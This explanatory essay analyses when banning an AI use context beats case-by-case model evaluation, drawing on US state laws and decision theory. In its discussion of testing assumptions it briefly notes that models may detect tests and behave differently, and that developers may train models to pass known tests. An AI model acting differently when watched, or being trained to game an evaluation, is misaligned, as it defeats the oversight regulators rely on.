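# When it is rational to rule out an AI deployment without evaluating the model

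## What ruling out a deployment without testing means

Before an AI model (the trained program underneath a product such as a chatbot) is used for a task, someone has to decide whether to allow it. They can test the model and deploy it if it does well enough, or they can rule out every model because of the task alone, without testing any. American states have recently written both kinds of rule, and mental health care has an example of each.

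Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* requires a licensed professional to conduct any therapy offered to the public, through AI or otherwise. Therapists may still use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping records, but they may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make therapeutic decisions on its own or "detect emotions or mental states". Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. These rules apply to every model, and the Act gives companies no process for submitting trial results, however good. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists six other states with bans: Colorado, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont.

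Utah lets an AI system from a company named Legion renew prescriptions for psychiatric maintenance drugs, such as SSRIs for depression and anxiety, as long as doctors keep agreeing with it. The system cannot start a new prescription or change a dose. The Utah Department of Commerce describes a test in stages. A physician checks each of the first 250 requests before the prescription goes to the pharmacy, and the AI and the physicians must agree in more than 98% of cases. Physicians review the next 1,000 requests after the fact, and the required agreement rises to more than 99%. After that, they check random samples every month.

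The difference between these jobs probably matters. For a renewal, a doctor's decision gives an answer to compare with the machine's, but it is much less clear what the right next sentence in a therapy session would be. Two laws on chatbots and children are a closer match. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that in October 2026 New York prohibited chatbots from using a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" with under-18s. A month earlier, California had instead required developers to assess the risk to children, show what they did to remove it and submit to an independent audit.

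### The terms, and who decides

A use context is the purpose and setting in which an AI system is used, regardless of the model. Examples are therapy for the public in Illinois and the renewal of existing psychiatric prescriptions. Evaluation means measuring what a model does. A categorical prohibition bans every model from a use context, and no test can exempt a particular model. Under case-by-case evaluation, someone tests each model for the use context and uses the result to decide whether to allow it. The EU AI Act contains both kinds of rule, since it bans some uses and allows others on conditions.

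The words "decides on the result" exclude much of what is called evaluation. They clearly include the trial that Abràmoff and Lavin reported in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, which tested an AI system that looks for diabetic eye disease without a doctor's help. The researchers fixed the pass marks in advance, so a failure would have shown up as a measured shortfall. The system had to catch more than 85% of the patients who had the disease and clear more than 82.5% of those who did not. It caught 87.2% and cleared 90.7%, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it.

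Utah runs its tests in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial of limited length and scale that comes before any decision on general permission. An earlier pilot with the company Doctronic covers about 190 common medicines. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) gives that pilot 12 months, requires monthly reports on how often doctors agree with the AI, and lets either side withdraw at any time. The Utah Department of Commerce calls the pilot a "controlled test" in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), but it is also a small deployment because it involves real patients and real medicines.

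Organisations that sell or buy AI face the same choice as legislators and regulators. Doctronic, which sells AI, left every injectable drug off its own list, a small categorical prohibition that it hopes to relax later. As a buyer, Japan's government asks its suppliers to test generative AI before release and again after a major update. A buyer's rules bind only its suppliers, whereas a legislature can bind everyone in its territory. A small buyer may have no practical way to test a model, but it can always decline to use one.

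It is sometimes unclear who has the authority to decide whether an AI can be deployed. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reports that the head of Utah's medical licensing board and his colleagues learned of the Doctronic pilot from the news, and that eleven board members then asked the state to halt it. Some experts think the product falls under the authority of the FDA, which had authorised no AI chatbots by July 2026. In August, after Utah had started its pilot, the FDA (2026) was still asking the public how it should evaluate medical devices built on generative AI, both before and after they reach the market.

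### Capabilities, uses and outcomes

Prohibitions on AI have different aims, and only one kind lets a decision-maker rule out a deployment without testing the model. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into three classes. Its "middle powers" are jurisdictions such as Japan, Brazil and the EU, which are influential as markets or rule-makers but host no developer of the most advanced models.

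A capability prohibition bans systems based on what they can do, regardless of how anyone uses them. An example would be a rule against models that can copy themselves onto other computers. Nobody can tell whether a model breaks such a rule without testing it, preferably before release, so this kind of ban implicitly requires evaluation.

A use prohibition, such as the Illinois ban on AI therapy, targets an application or setting regardless of what the system can do. An inspector has to find out what a clinic or website is doing with AI, but not how good the AI is. The weakness, as Schwab and colleagues point out, is that an inspector can act only after somebody has broken the rule, whereas a tester can catch a capability before release.

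An outcome prohibition bans a specified harmful result, regardless of design or intent. For example, a law could make a company liable for every injury caused by its chatbot's advice. The company could still deploy the chatbot, and the evidence would come afterwards from incident reports and lawsuits.

A categorical prohibition, as defined above, is therefore a use prohibition. Governments also mostly prohibit uses. Of the 127 prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues found, 90 address a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. About half of the use prohibitions are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability prohibitions. None of the 127 defines a capability threshold at which it takes effect, which would make the capability prohibitions hard to enforce even with a good test. The sample excludes the United States and China, so these proportions may not hold there.

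New York's law on companion chatbots is a less clear-cut example of ruling out a deployment without testing than the Illinois Act. It applies only to conversations with children, and it forbids a list of behaviours in that setting. Companion chatbots for teenagers remain legal if they avoid those behaviours, and a developer who wants to be sure that its chatbot does so will have to test it.

### What a ban can rest on

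A legislature can forbid a use without evaluating the model and still have evidence for its decision, as the Illinois legislature did. It passed the Act almost unanimously, and Silverboard and Santana (2025), in *New Illinois Law Restricts Use of AI in Mental Health Therapy*, trace the vote at least partly to news stories about therapy chatbots that had given clients inaccurate and sometimes harmful recommendations. This evidence about earlier models deserves some weight because similar companies build later models with similar methods. It deserves less weight than a test of the model in question, because newspapers report the conversations that went wrong and a model from 2026 may not share the faults of one from 2024.

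Other evidence concerns the task itself, and a regulator can have it before anyone applies to deploy a model. Alan Smith, the family physician who heads Utah's medical licensing board, told Perrone that when he sees patients after six months, he often finds that their medical history or situation has changed. If so, renewing an old prescription is riskier than it looks, whether a person or an AI does it. This isn't enough to rule out AI, because a model could ask about the changes, and Doctronic's does ask about medical history.

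A decision-maker can also learn from the incentives of the people involved. Doctronic earns more if its system handles more renewals, and the physicians whose agreement is counted in the pilot's published results work for the company. A regulator who knew only this would have a reason to discount a good score somewhat, though it doesn't show that the results are wrong. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, complained to Perrone that Utah was mostly taking the company's word and should have demanded data on refills before the launch. The state has since begun an independent review.

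### Two errors, with small numbers

Before testing a particular model, a decision-maker uses all of this background evidence to estimate the probability that the model is acceptable. This estimate is the prior probability. A model is acceptable if deploying it in the use context would do more good than harm, and unacceptable if deploying it would do more harm than good.

Suppose that developers want to bring 100 models into some use context, and the regulator's best guess is that 30 are acceptable and 70 are not. The prior probability for any one of them is 30%. The same belief in the form of odds is 3 to 7, acceptable against unacceptable. Suppose also that each acceptable model would bring 10 units of benefit, in whatever unit the regulator cares about, and each unacceptable one would do 20 units of damage. (These figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to come by.)

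The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Deploying an untested model has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 20 = −11, while refusing it has an expected value of 0. A rational decision-maker here is one who picks the option with the highest expected value given what is known at the time, and so would refuse the model.

A test can make two kinds of error. A wrong approval deploys an unacceptable model, and a wrong refusal keeps out an acceptable one. If the test passes 27 of the 30 acceptable models and 7 of the 70 unacceptable ones, it makes 3 wrong refusals and 7 wrong approvals. A ban makes 30 wrong refusals and no wrong approvals. The table compares these policies with two less favourable versions of the test.

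| Policy | Acceptable models deployed | Unacceptable models deployed | Value for all 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy everything | 30 | 70 | −1,100 |
| Ban the use | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test that passes 7 of the 70 | 27 | 7 | +130 |
| Test that passes 14 of the 70 | 27 | 14 | −10 |
| First test, at a cost of 2 units per model | 27 | 7 | −70 |

An unacceptable model does twice as much harm as an acceptable one does good, so deployment is worthwhile only when the odds that a model is acceptable are better than 2 to 1. Before testing, the odds are 3 to 7. Among models that pass the first test, they are 27 to 7, or nearly 4 to 1, so deployment is worthwhile. The second test passes twice as many unacceptable models, so the odds among models that pass it are 27 to 14, slightly under 2 to 1, and the regulator would do better to refuse even those models.

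Actual results are less clear-cut, as in the Doctronic pilot. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one physician found the renewal appropriate. Physicians also called 31% of the AI's clinical escalations to a doctor "overly cautious".

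Those are mistakes the AI might make about patients. Wrong approval and wrong refusal are mistakes the regulator makes about the model as a whole. The regulator has to use judgement to decide what the AI's mistakes about patients imply for approving or refusing the model. Utah set Legion a mark of more than 98% agreement. Doctronic's system would fall short of that on either count, though the two companies handle different drugs and the two figures may not measure quite the same thing. A disagreement about an asthma inhaler also matters less than one about a blood thinner. And agreement with doctors covers only harms, not benefits. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits.

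Wrongly refusing a deployment means losing its benefits. The Utah Department of Commerce estimates that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to behavioural health care. If the state keeps out a safe system that would have helped some of them, those people go on waiting for care, and nobody records the harm in an incident report.

### What a ban has to beat

If most models would do harm, banning them all is clearly better than unrestricted deployment, the first row of the table. It is harder to tell whether a categorical ban has a higher expected value than the best testing regime the decision-maker could put in place, given the money, staff, time and legal powers it has or could get. In the invented example, the ban's expected value is 1,100 units higher than that of unrestricted deployment but 130 units lower than that of the first test.

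The phrase "could put in place" excludes an ideal test that nobody knows how to run. It also means we can't assume that an existing test is the best one possible. Existing tests are often weak. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluation and verification in their twenty jurisdictions. Only six are in binding law, 90 provide for self-assessment, and the great majority name a kind of test without saying what would count as passing. Letting developers assess their own models with no standard for passing is close to unrestricted deployment, so showing that a ban is better than such a regime shows little more than that it is better than no restrictions. Utah's staged review shows that a state can do better, at least for a narrow task.

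The table's value of zero for a ban assumes that everyone obeys it. But 56% of the prohibitions in the same study don't specify who would detect a breach, and 27 of the 39 absolute bans, the strictest kind, include no means of detection. Some banned models will reach users anyway, without tests to screen out the worst of them, and the ban's value will then be negative.

Even when both sides are described fairly, the ban is initially harder to justify, because a theorem of decision theory holds that free information never lowers a single rational agent's expected utility. Anyone who wants to rule out a use without testing has to explain why the theorem does not apply or why the information would be worth nothing.

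## When no test result could change the decision

The theorem about free information comes from a proof that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. He was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer about betting on a horse. Someone who knows only that the champion jockey will ride can work out a different probability of the horse winning from someone who knows much more about the race. Each probability is correct relative to the evidence behind it, so it isn't obvious why everybody prefers to bet using the better-informed one. Good answered that using it pays at least as well on average. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) finds the same idea in earlier work, including a note that Frank Ramsey never published and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

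The proof also shows that free information is worth nothing when no result would change the agent's choice. A regulator in that position loses nothing by ruling out a use without testing the model, even if the test is free and everyone involved is honest.

### Why free information cannot lower expected utility

Utility measures how much an agent values an outcome, and Good's agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility. The agent is "Bayesian" because, after seeing a test result, it replaces each probability with the probability given that result. It then chooses again.

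Suppose a regulator believes that 20% of the models developers want to deploy in some use context are acceptable. An acceptable model would bring 1 unit of benefit, and an unacceptable one would do 2 units of damage. A free test passes 90% of acceptable models and 5% of unacceptable ones. These figures are invented, like the earlier ones. The table splits the expected utility of each option into the part from models that pass and the part from models that fail.

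| Option | Part from a pass | Part from a fail | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 0.18 − 0.08 = +0.10 | 0.02 − 1.52 = −1.50 | −1.40 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 0.18 is the 20% chance that the model is acceptable, times the 90% chance that an acceptable model passes, times 1 unit of benefit. The 0.08 is the 80% chance that the model is unacceptable, times the 5% chance that an unacceptable model passes, times 2 units of damage.

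A regulator who decides without looking at the result has to choose one row and take its total, while one who looks first can choose the best entry in each column. Each column's best entry is at least as high as any other entry in that column, so the best entries add up to at least as much as any row. Here the best entries, 0.10 and 0, add up to 0.10, while the best row adds up to 0.

The same argument works for any number of options and results. If V(a, k) is the part of option a's expected utility that comes from result k, then

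Σₖ maxₐ V(a, k) ≥ maxₐ Σₖ V(a, k).

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare choosing after seeing a test result to setting taxes state by state. A government that can set a different tax regime in each American state can do at least as well as one that must apply a single regime nationwide, because it can choose the same regime everywhere. Choosing with the test result and choosing without it are equally good only when one option is best, or tied for best, under every result.

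The theorem is about expectations before the result arrives, so a particular result can still mislead. In the example, 4% of all models are unacceptable but pass the test, and a regulator who deploys one of them would have done better not to test it.

### What the proof assumes

The theorem applies only if the information is free. Ahmed and Salow count time and lost opportunities as costs, as well as money, so a free test would take no staff away from other work and delay nobody's treatment. No real test is free in this sense. The theorem gives the value of a test before the regulator subtracts its cost, and the remainder can be negative.

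Gathering the information must also not change the events that make an option succeed or fail, though it may change what the agent believes. Reading a barometer meets this condition because it doesn't change the weather. Testing an AI model can violate it by changing how the model behaves. A developer who knows what is in the test can train the model to pass it, and a model that detects that it is being tested may act differently during the test.

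The agent must be certain to update correctly on the result and then choose the best option. There must also be only one agent. Regulators, developers and legislators want different things, and what one of them can find out may change what the others do.

Even if all these assumptions hold, a test can be worthless. This is the simplest case for a ban, because it doesn't depend on anyone behaving badly.

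### The threshold for a useful pass

Let p be the prior probability that a model is acceptable, B the benefit of deploying an acceptable model, and L the loss from deploying an unacceptable one. Let s be the share of acceptable models that pass the test and f the share of unacceptable models that pass. Deploying whatever passes then gains p × s × B on average and loses (1 − p) × f × L. The gain is larger when

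p/(1 − p) × s/f > L/B.

The first term on the left is the prior odds that the model is acceptable. The second is the likelihood ratio of a pass, which measures how strongly a pass favours "acceptable" over "unacceptable". Their product is the odds after a pass, which must exceed the ratio of loss to benefit.

In the example, the prior odds are 0.25 and the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.05 = 18, so the odds after a pass are 4.5. This exceeds the threshold of 2 set by L = 2 and B = 1, so the regulator should deploy models that pass and refuse the rest. The free test is worth 0.18 − 0.08 = 0.10 per model.

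Now suppose that an unacceptable model would do 50 units of damage and nothing else changes. The odds that a model is acceptable after it passes are still 4.5, but they would need to exceed 50 to justify deployment. Deploying the models that pass would bring an expected benefit of 0.18 and expected damage of 2.00, so the regulator should refuse a model whether it passes or fails. The test is therefore worth nothing, even though it is free and, by most standards, quite good. It could even do harm if a pass created so much political pressure that deployment always followed, because holding the test would then have an expected utility of −1.82.

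The 0.10 in the milder case is the value of information, the difference between the expected utility of deciding with the information and without it. Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, worked out this quantity in the 1960s for a company that is bidding for a contract and wants to know its competitors' lowest bid. It is also the most an agent should be willing to pay for the information, which is how the lecture slides *Sequential Decisions* introduce it.

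Howard's calculation also gives the value of perfect information, which is the value of an infallible test. It is 0.20 in both versions of the example, since an infallible test would let the regulator deploy exactly the 20% of models that are acceptable. So with L = 50 the regulator would gain from knowing which models are acceptable, but this test isn't accurate enough to change the decision. A test would need a likelihood ratio above 200 to be of any use. If it still passed 90% of acceptable models, it could pass no more than about one in 220 unacceptable models.

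The value of this test also depends on how close the decision was before testing. It is highest, at 0.17, when L is 0.25, because the regulator would then be indifferent between deploying and refusing an untested model. It falls to zero at L = 4.5, where a pass no longer justifies deployment, and when L is below about 0.03, because the regulator would then deploy even a model that failed. The low-L case is probably why few people would demand a safety trial of a spell-checker.

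### When the test gives a score

A pass mark gives the same result to a model that barely passes and one that does superbly. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, instead considers a regulator who sees a score. The paper uses signal detection theory, a statistical method for deciding whether a noisy reading contains a signal. It asks how unequal the costs of the two possible errors, false alarms and missed signals, have to be before a regulator should act without waiting for better science.

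In the model, a higher score means stronger evidence of harm. Harmless products' scores follow a bell curve centered on 0, and harmful products' scores follow an equally wide bell curve centered on a higher number, d′ ("d-prime"). If d′ is large, the curves barely overlap and the score is informative. If d′ is zero, the curves are identical and the score doesn't help distinguish harmful products from harmless ones. The regulator picks a cutoff, x\*, and stops any product that scores above it. Lowering the cutoff stops more harmful products but also more harmless ones.

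Kaivanto shows that the best cutoff satisfies

l(x\*) = P(harmless)/P(harmful) × (C_FP − C_TN)/(C_FN − C_TP),

where l(x) is how many times likelier the score x is for a harmful product than for a harmless one. C_FP is the cost of stopping a harmless product and C_TN the cost of allowing it, so C_FP − C_TN is the extra cost of a wrong refusal, or B. In the same way, C_FN − C_TP is the extra cost of a wrong approval, or L. The condition becomes l(x\*) = p/(1 − p) × B/L. This is the earlier threshold turned upside down, because it measures evidence of harm where the earlier formula measured evidence of acceptability.

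As L grows, the right-hand side shrinks and the cutoff falls. If it fell without limit, every possible score would lie above it, and the regulator would intervene whatever current experiments showed. Kaivanto calls this a corner solution, because it is at a corner of the graph that plots harmful products stopped against harmless products stopped. The regulator allows everything at the opposite corner. Between the two corners, the evidence still matters and the best policy is to wait and monitor.

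With finite costs the regulator never quite reaches the corner. For the bell curves above, the cutoff is

x\* = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[pB/((1 − p)L)],

and the logarithm goes to minus infinity only if L is infinite, or if p or B is zero. An infinite L would mean that no benefit could ever compensate for the harm, and Kaivanto sets such values aside. For any finite L, some extremely good score would still justify deployment. Kaivanto therefore treats the regulator as being at the corner when the chance of such a surprising score is below a small tolerance that the regulator chooses.

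The table applies Kaivanto's formula to the harsher version of the running example, with p = 0.2, B = 1 and L = 50. Its second column shows how often a randomly chosen unacceptable model would score worse than a randomly chosen acceptable one.

| d′ | Unacceptable model scores worse | Acceptable models that score well enough to deploy | Value of the free test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% of the time | fewer than 1 in a million | 0.00000003 |
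| 2 | 92% | 5% | 0.005 |
| 3 | 98% | 40% | 0.06 |

With d′ = 1 the test has some value, because the likelihood ratio of a bell-curve score has no upper limit and a low enough score could outweigh any finite loss. But the value is so small that the envelope would not be worth opening. With d′ = 3 the same regulator, with the same fears, should test. A high ratio of loss to benefit therefore doesn't justify ignoring the evidence unless the available tests are also poor at separating acceptable models from unacceptable ones.

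Real tests usually have a best possible score, such as every question answered correctly. If some unacceptable models would also get that score, the likelihood ratio has a maximum. A regulator can then reach the corner exactly with finite costs, as in the pass-or-fail example, where the maximum was 18. Kaivanto's result that the optimum only approaches the corner depends on the bell curves having endless tails.

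An approval that is hard to undo removes the chance to decide later with better evidence. Kaivanto adds the value of that lost chance to the formula's cost of a wrong approval, which strengthens the case for refusal. Harm that the ban itself causes also counts, and it weakens that case. Kaivanto's example is the phase-out of the gases that were destroying the ozone layer. Some of the replacements turned out to be toxic to laboratory animals, and some cost many times more, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries. If a ban on AI therapy led some people to confide in a worse chatbot that nobody had offered as therapy, the calculation should include that harm too.

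Kaivanto also doubts that anyone can list these costs for a general-purpose model, since its possible uses are open-ended. The costs are easier to estimate for a single use context, which is one reason to decide on each context separately.

### Theories that permit refusing free evidence

Good's theorem assumes that rational agents maximise expected utility, and some philosophers reject that assumption. *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (Buchak, 2010) argues that looking for more evidence is sometimes irrational as a means to one's ends. This happens when the risk that the evidence will mislead outweighs the gain from evidence that doesn't.

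Buchak's theory gives extra weight to bad outcomes. The calculation, as explained in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019), starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by r(q), where q is the probability of doing at least that well and r describes the agent's attitude to risk. If r(q) = q, the result is ordinary expected utility. The paper's main example of a cautious agent has r(q) = q², and so values an option at the average utility of the worse of two independent tries.

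Suppose the regulator in the running example is cautious in this way, with L = 2. Deploying whatever passes has a 4% chance of losing 2 units, a 78% chance of changing nothing and an 18% chance of gaining 1. Its ordinary expected utility is +0.10, but its risk-weighted value is

−2 + 0.96² × 2 + 0.18² × 1 = −0.124.

Refusing every model has a value of 0, so the regulator prefers a ban. But once a model has passed, the probability that it is acceptable is 9/11, and deploying it has a value of −2 + (9/11)² × 3 = +0.008, so the regulator would deploy it. A regulator who foresees this should decline to see the result, even for free.

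Other theories share this problem with Buchak's formula. Campbell-Moore and Salow cite a proof by Peter Wakker that any theory that violates the sure-thing principle will sometimes recommend turning down free evidence, provided that agents choose at each step whatever looks best at that step. The sure-thing principle says that an outcome two options share should not affect the choice between them.

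In *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, Ye defends the value of evidence by dropping that proviso. For an agent who is certain to follow the plan that looked best at the start, more evidence is never worse than less, because the plan can be to ignore it. The test therefore can't harm such a regulator, but it doesn't help this cautious one, whose best plan is to refuse the model whatever the result. So on Buchak's theory a ban can be right at L = 2, where expected utility theory recommends testing.

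Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of caution is rational. Richard Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs argue that only agents who maximise expected utility are rational, and Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, replies that their arguments fail. For AI regulation, the number of decisions may matter more than how that dispute is resolved. If the same regulator judges a policy of testing 100 models as a whole, and the models turn out well or badly independently of one another, good and bad outcomes largely average out. The policy then has a risk-weighted value of about +7, compared with 0 for a ban. Buchak's theory supports a ban mainly when a single deployment is very large, or when many models are likely to share the same fault.

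A regulator with little experience of a use context might also have no single prior, and may find it more honest to say that between 5% and 40% of models are acceptable than to say 20%. Theories of imprecise probability allow this, and Ye notes that under some of them free evidence is not always worth having. One rule is to compare the options by their lowest expected utility across the range of probabilities and choose the highest. Suppose a regulator who follows this rule is sure that 80% of models are acceptable, and that L is 2, so deploying an untested model has an expected utility of +0.4. A laboratory then offers to reveal whether a model's light came up green or red, but nobody has any idea which colour means "acceptable". After seeing either colour, the regulator's probability that the model is acceptable ranges from 0 to 100%, so the regulator refuses it. By this rule, the regulator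 would do better to decline the laboratory's offer.

The example is odd, and it doesn't support a ban, because the regulator avoids the evidence in order to keep deploying. A pessimistic regulator who would refuse untested models has no such reason to avoid a free test. After seeing the result, the pessimist will deploy only if deployment then has a positive expected utility on every probability in the range. Testing first and deploying only in those cases can't have a negative expected utility on any of those probabilities, so it is at least as good as a ban.

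Ahmed and Salow raise a different difficulty, about evidence that an agent cannot identify exactly. In their example, an unmarked clock has a single hand that can point in any of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. A glance narrows the position down to three neighbouring numbers. If the hand is at 53, the possibilities are 52, 53 and 54. Two of the three are even, so someone who looks will pay 60 cents for a bet that wins a dollar if the number is even, and will lose. If the hand is at an even number, two of the three possibilities are odd, and looking is misleading in the same way. It is therefore better not to look. The example requires that people can have evidence without knowing exactly what it is, which many philosophers deny. The difficulty seems to matter little for a regulator who receives a certificate marked "pass" or "fail".

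### When the prior goes out of date

Whether a test is worthless depends on p, and an old estimate of p may be badly wrong once models have improved. With s = 0.9, f = 0.05 and B = 1 in the threshold formula, the free test is useful when p lies between the two values in each row.

| Loss from an unacceptable model | A pass starts to justify deployment | Even a fail no longer rules it out |
|---|---|---|
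| L = 2 | p = 10% | p = 95% |
| L = 10 | p = 36% | p = 99% |
| L = 50 | p = 74% | p = 99.8% |

With L = 50, the ban would still be right even if the regulator were wrong by a factor of three. With L = 10, a ban is also right at p = 20%, but a modest improvement in models would make it wrong, perhaps within a single generation. So the objection is serious for bans that only just pass the threshold, but much weaker for bans that pass it by a wide margin. Progress can also increase both L and B without changing their ratio. For example, a more persuasive therapy chatbot would probably attract more clients, so it would do more good if it were acceptable and more harm if it weren't.

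A further problem, even at L = 50, is that a ban covers many models, and a test that is worthless for deciding about one model may still be valuable for deciding about the whole group. Suppose the regulator's 20% comes from uncertainty about the state of the technology. There is an 80% chance that only 5% of models are acceptable, and a 20% chance that 80% are. Testing a single model still can't justify deploying it, so that test alone is worth nothing. But suppose the regulator tests 20 models. If the technology is poor, about 2 will pass, and if it is good, about 15 will. After seeing 15 passes, the regulator can be almost certain that the technology is good, which raises the prior odds for each model to 4 and the odds after a pass to 72. Since 72 exceeds 50, the regulator should deploy the models that passed. Before any results are in, testing the 20 models together is worth about 0.9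 units.

This calculation assumes that the test still passes only 5% of unacceptable models. Fifteen passes could also mean that developers have learned how to get bad models through, so the regulator would need to check f independently before treating a run of passes as evidence that models have improved.

Kaivanto also expects opposing interest groups to dispute the costs, the behaviour of the test and the regulator's tolerance for surprises. The less people trust the test, the worse these disputes get. Someone who thinks d′ is zero will see no information in the results and will base the decision entirely on the prior and the costs. Kaivanto predicts that society will then polarise, with some groups demanding an end to all restrictions and others demanding a complete stop.

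The formula can narrow such a dispute, because people who disagree about p may still be on the same side of the threshold. At L = 50, someone who thinks 10% of models are acceptable and someone who thinks 60% are should both refuse a model that has passed this test. A legislature that bans a use on these grounds could publish the value of p at which it would change its mind (74% in this example) and a date for checking it. Evidence about whether the share of acceptable models has reached that value could come from places where the use is legal.

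## Uses whose harm does not depend on how well the model works

If a use is banned because few models are acceptable for it, the ban can become outdated as models improve. But some uses would do harm even with a flawless model, and improvements weaken the case for banning those much less.

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, imagine an American state that abolishes its minimum driving age. It licenses anyone who passes a driving test and whom a statistical model rates as unlikely to have an accident in the next year. The model works worse than the state hoped, partly because its developers had no data on drivers under 16 and used speeding violations as a stand-in for accidents. Better data would reduce the harm from the model's errors. But even if it predicted every accident correctly, parents still couldn't plan ahead, because nobody would know when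 a child would qualify, and other teenagers would still bully those who failed.

### The fixed part of the harm

Let q measure how well a model works, from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). The value of deploying it is

V(q) = G(q) − M(q) − F,

where G(q) is the gain from the use, M(q) is the harm from the model's mistakes, and F is the harm that the use does with any model. As q rises, G usually rises and M falls to zero, so the best possible result is G(1) − F. If F is larger than G(1), no model is acceptable. The prior probability in the threshold formula is then zero, and no test result can raise it. Even an infallible test would be worth nothing.

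Suppose a perfect model would bring a gain of 10 units. If the fixed harm F is 12, even a perfect model does net harm, so a ban loses nothing. If F is 4, a perfect model is worth 6 units. A mediocre model that gains 7 units and does 5 units of damage through its mistakes is worth −2. The regulator then has to test models to tell them apart, and the fixed harm only raises the standard they must meet.

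A decision-maker can sometimes put an upper limit on G(1) without looking at any model. A chain of shops that loses $1 million a year to theft can't save more than that by installing cameras that predict which customers intend to steal, however accurate the predictions are. F is usually harder to estimate, and it should include only harm that the AI adds. Judges who set bail without an algorithm already jail people based on guesses about what they will do, so using an algorithm to make those guesses adds no harm of that kind to F.

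### When accuracy adds to the harm

Greater accuracy can also make a use more harmful. Suppose a government films a protest of 10,000 people and uses face recognition to find and punish those who came. A poor system identifies 6,000 of them and wrongly flags 1,000 people who stayed at home. A better one identifies 9,900 and wrongly flags 10. With the better system, the government unjustly punishes 9,910 people instead of 7,000, so a regulator who approved the more accurate system would approve the more harmful one. Fear of the cameras may also keep people away from protests. That effect belongs in F, because a poor system may do nearly as much of this damage as a good one, as long as the public doesn't know how poor it is.

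Social scoring, which the EU AI Act bans, is also harmful however well the model works. An authority rates people on their general conduct and then uses the rating in unrelated decisions, such as refusing someone a flat because of unpaid parking fines from years ago. With more accurate records, fewer people would escape the penalty, but the fines would still be irrelevant to the decision about the flat.

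This depends on the purpose. The same face recognition could be used to find lost children, and accuracy would then be an advantage. Facebook's system for predicting suicide is a harder case. Wang and colleagues object that it threatens privacy, and a more accurate version would presumably reveal more about people who had told nobody how they felt. It would also send help to more people who needed it. When the benefit and the harm both grow with accuracy, a regulator has to weigh them against each other, and it helps to know how accurate the system is.

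### Decisions based on predicting what people will do

Wang and colleagues object to a whole class of systems they call predictive optimization, in which machine learning predicts something about a person's future and somebody uses the prediction to make a decision about that person. The class excludes software that applies hand-written welfare rules and software that imitates past human essay graders.

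Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and found 47 examples. They then examined eight that were especially consequential and well enough documented to criticise. The best known is COMPAS, which American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. The other seven predict child maltreatment, job performance, school dropout, loan repayment, suicide, medical need and life insurance risk. Developers commonly advertise such systems as accurate, fair and efficient.

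The table lists the seven flaws that Wang and colleagues found. They argue that no technical fix removes any of them. That seems too strong for some of the flaws, so the last column gives a more mixed answer.

| Flaw | Example | Would a better model cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| A correct prediction doesn't show which decision would help | High bail, set because a defendant seems likely to reoffend, can make reoffending likelier | No. Developers would have to study the effects of the decisions |
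| The model predicts a stand-in for the real goal | Optum's ImpactPro predicts healthcare costs instead of healthcare needs | No. It would predict the stand-in better |
| The training data don't match the place of use | Violent reoffending in some places is less than a tenth as common as in one bail tool's data, so too many people go to jail | Largely, if developers can get local data |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | COMPAS has 137 pieces of information and does about as well as a formula with two | Only as far as the outcome is predictable at all |
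| Error rates differ between groups | COMPAS raises false alarms at different rates for different racial groups | Only if it makes almost no mistakes |
| People can't effectively challenge a decision | A Dutch system wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud | No, though fewer people would need to |
| People adapt their behaviour to the score | Defendants can guess which answers to COMPAS's questions look good | Usually not |

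The flaw about groups is partly due to arithmetic. Suppose that 50 of 100 defendants in group A would reoffend, and 20 of 100 in group B. In both groups, a tool flags 60% of the people who would reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags would reoffend. It then flags 20 of the 50 people in group A who would not reoffend (40%), and 8 of the 80 in group B (10%). Any tool for which those first two rates are the same in both groups will have unequal rates of false alarms, unless the groups reoffend equally often or the people it flags always reoffend.

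An accurate score can also create bad incentives. American transplant officials considered giving kidneys to the patients who, according to a model, would live longest afterwards. Patients whose kidneys failed young would have had a better chance of a transplant, so the scheme would have given people with kidney disease less reason to look after their kidneys. Officials rejected it partly because of this incentive, which a more accurate prediction of survival would not have removed.

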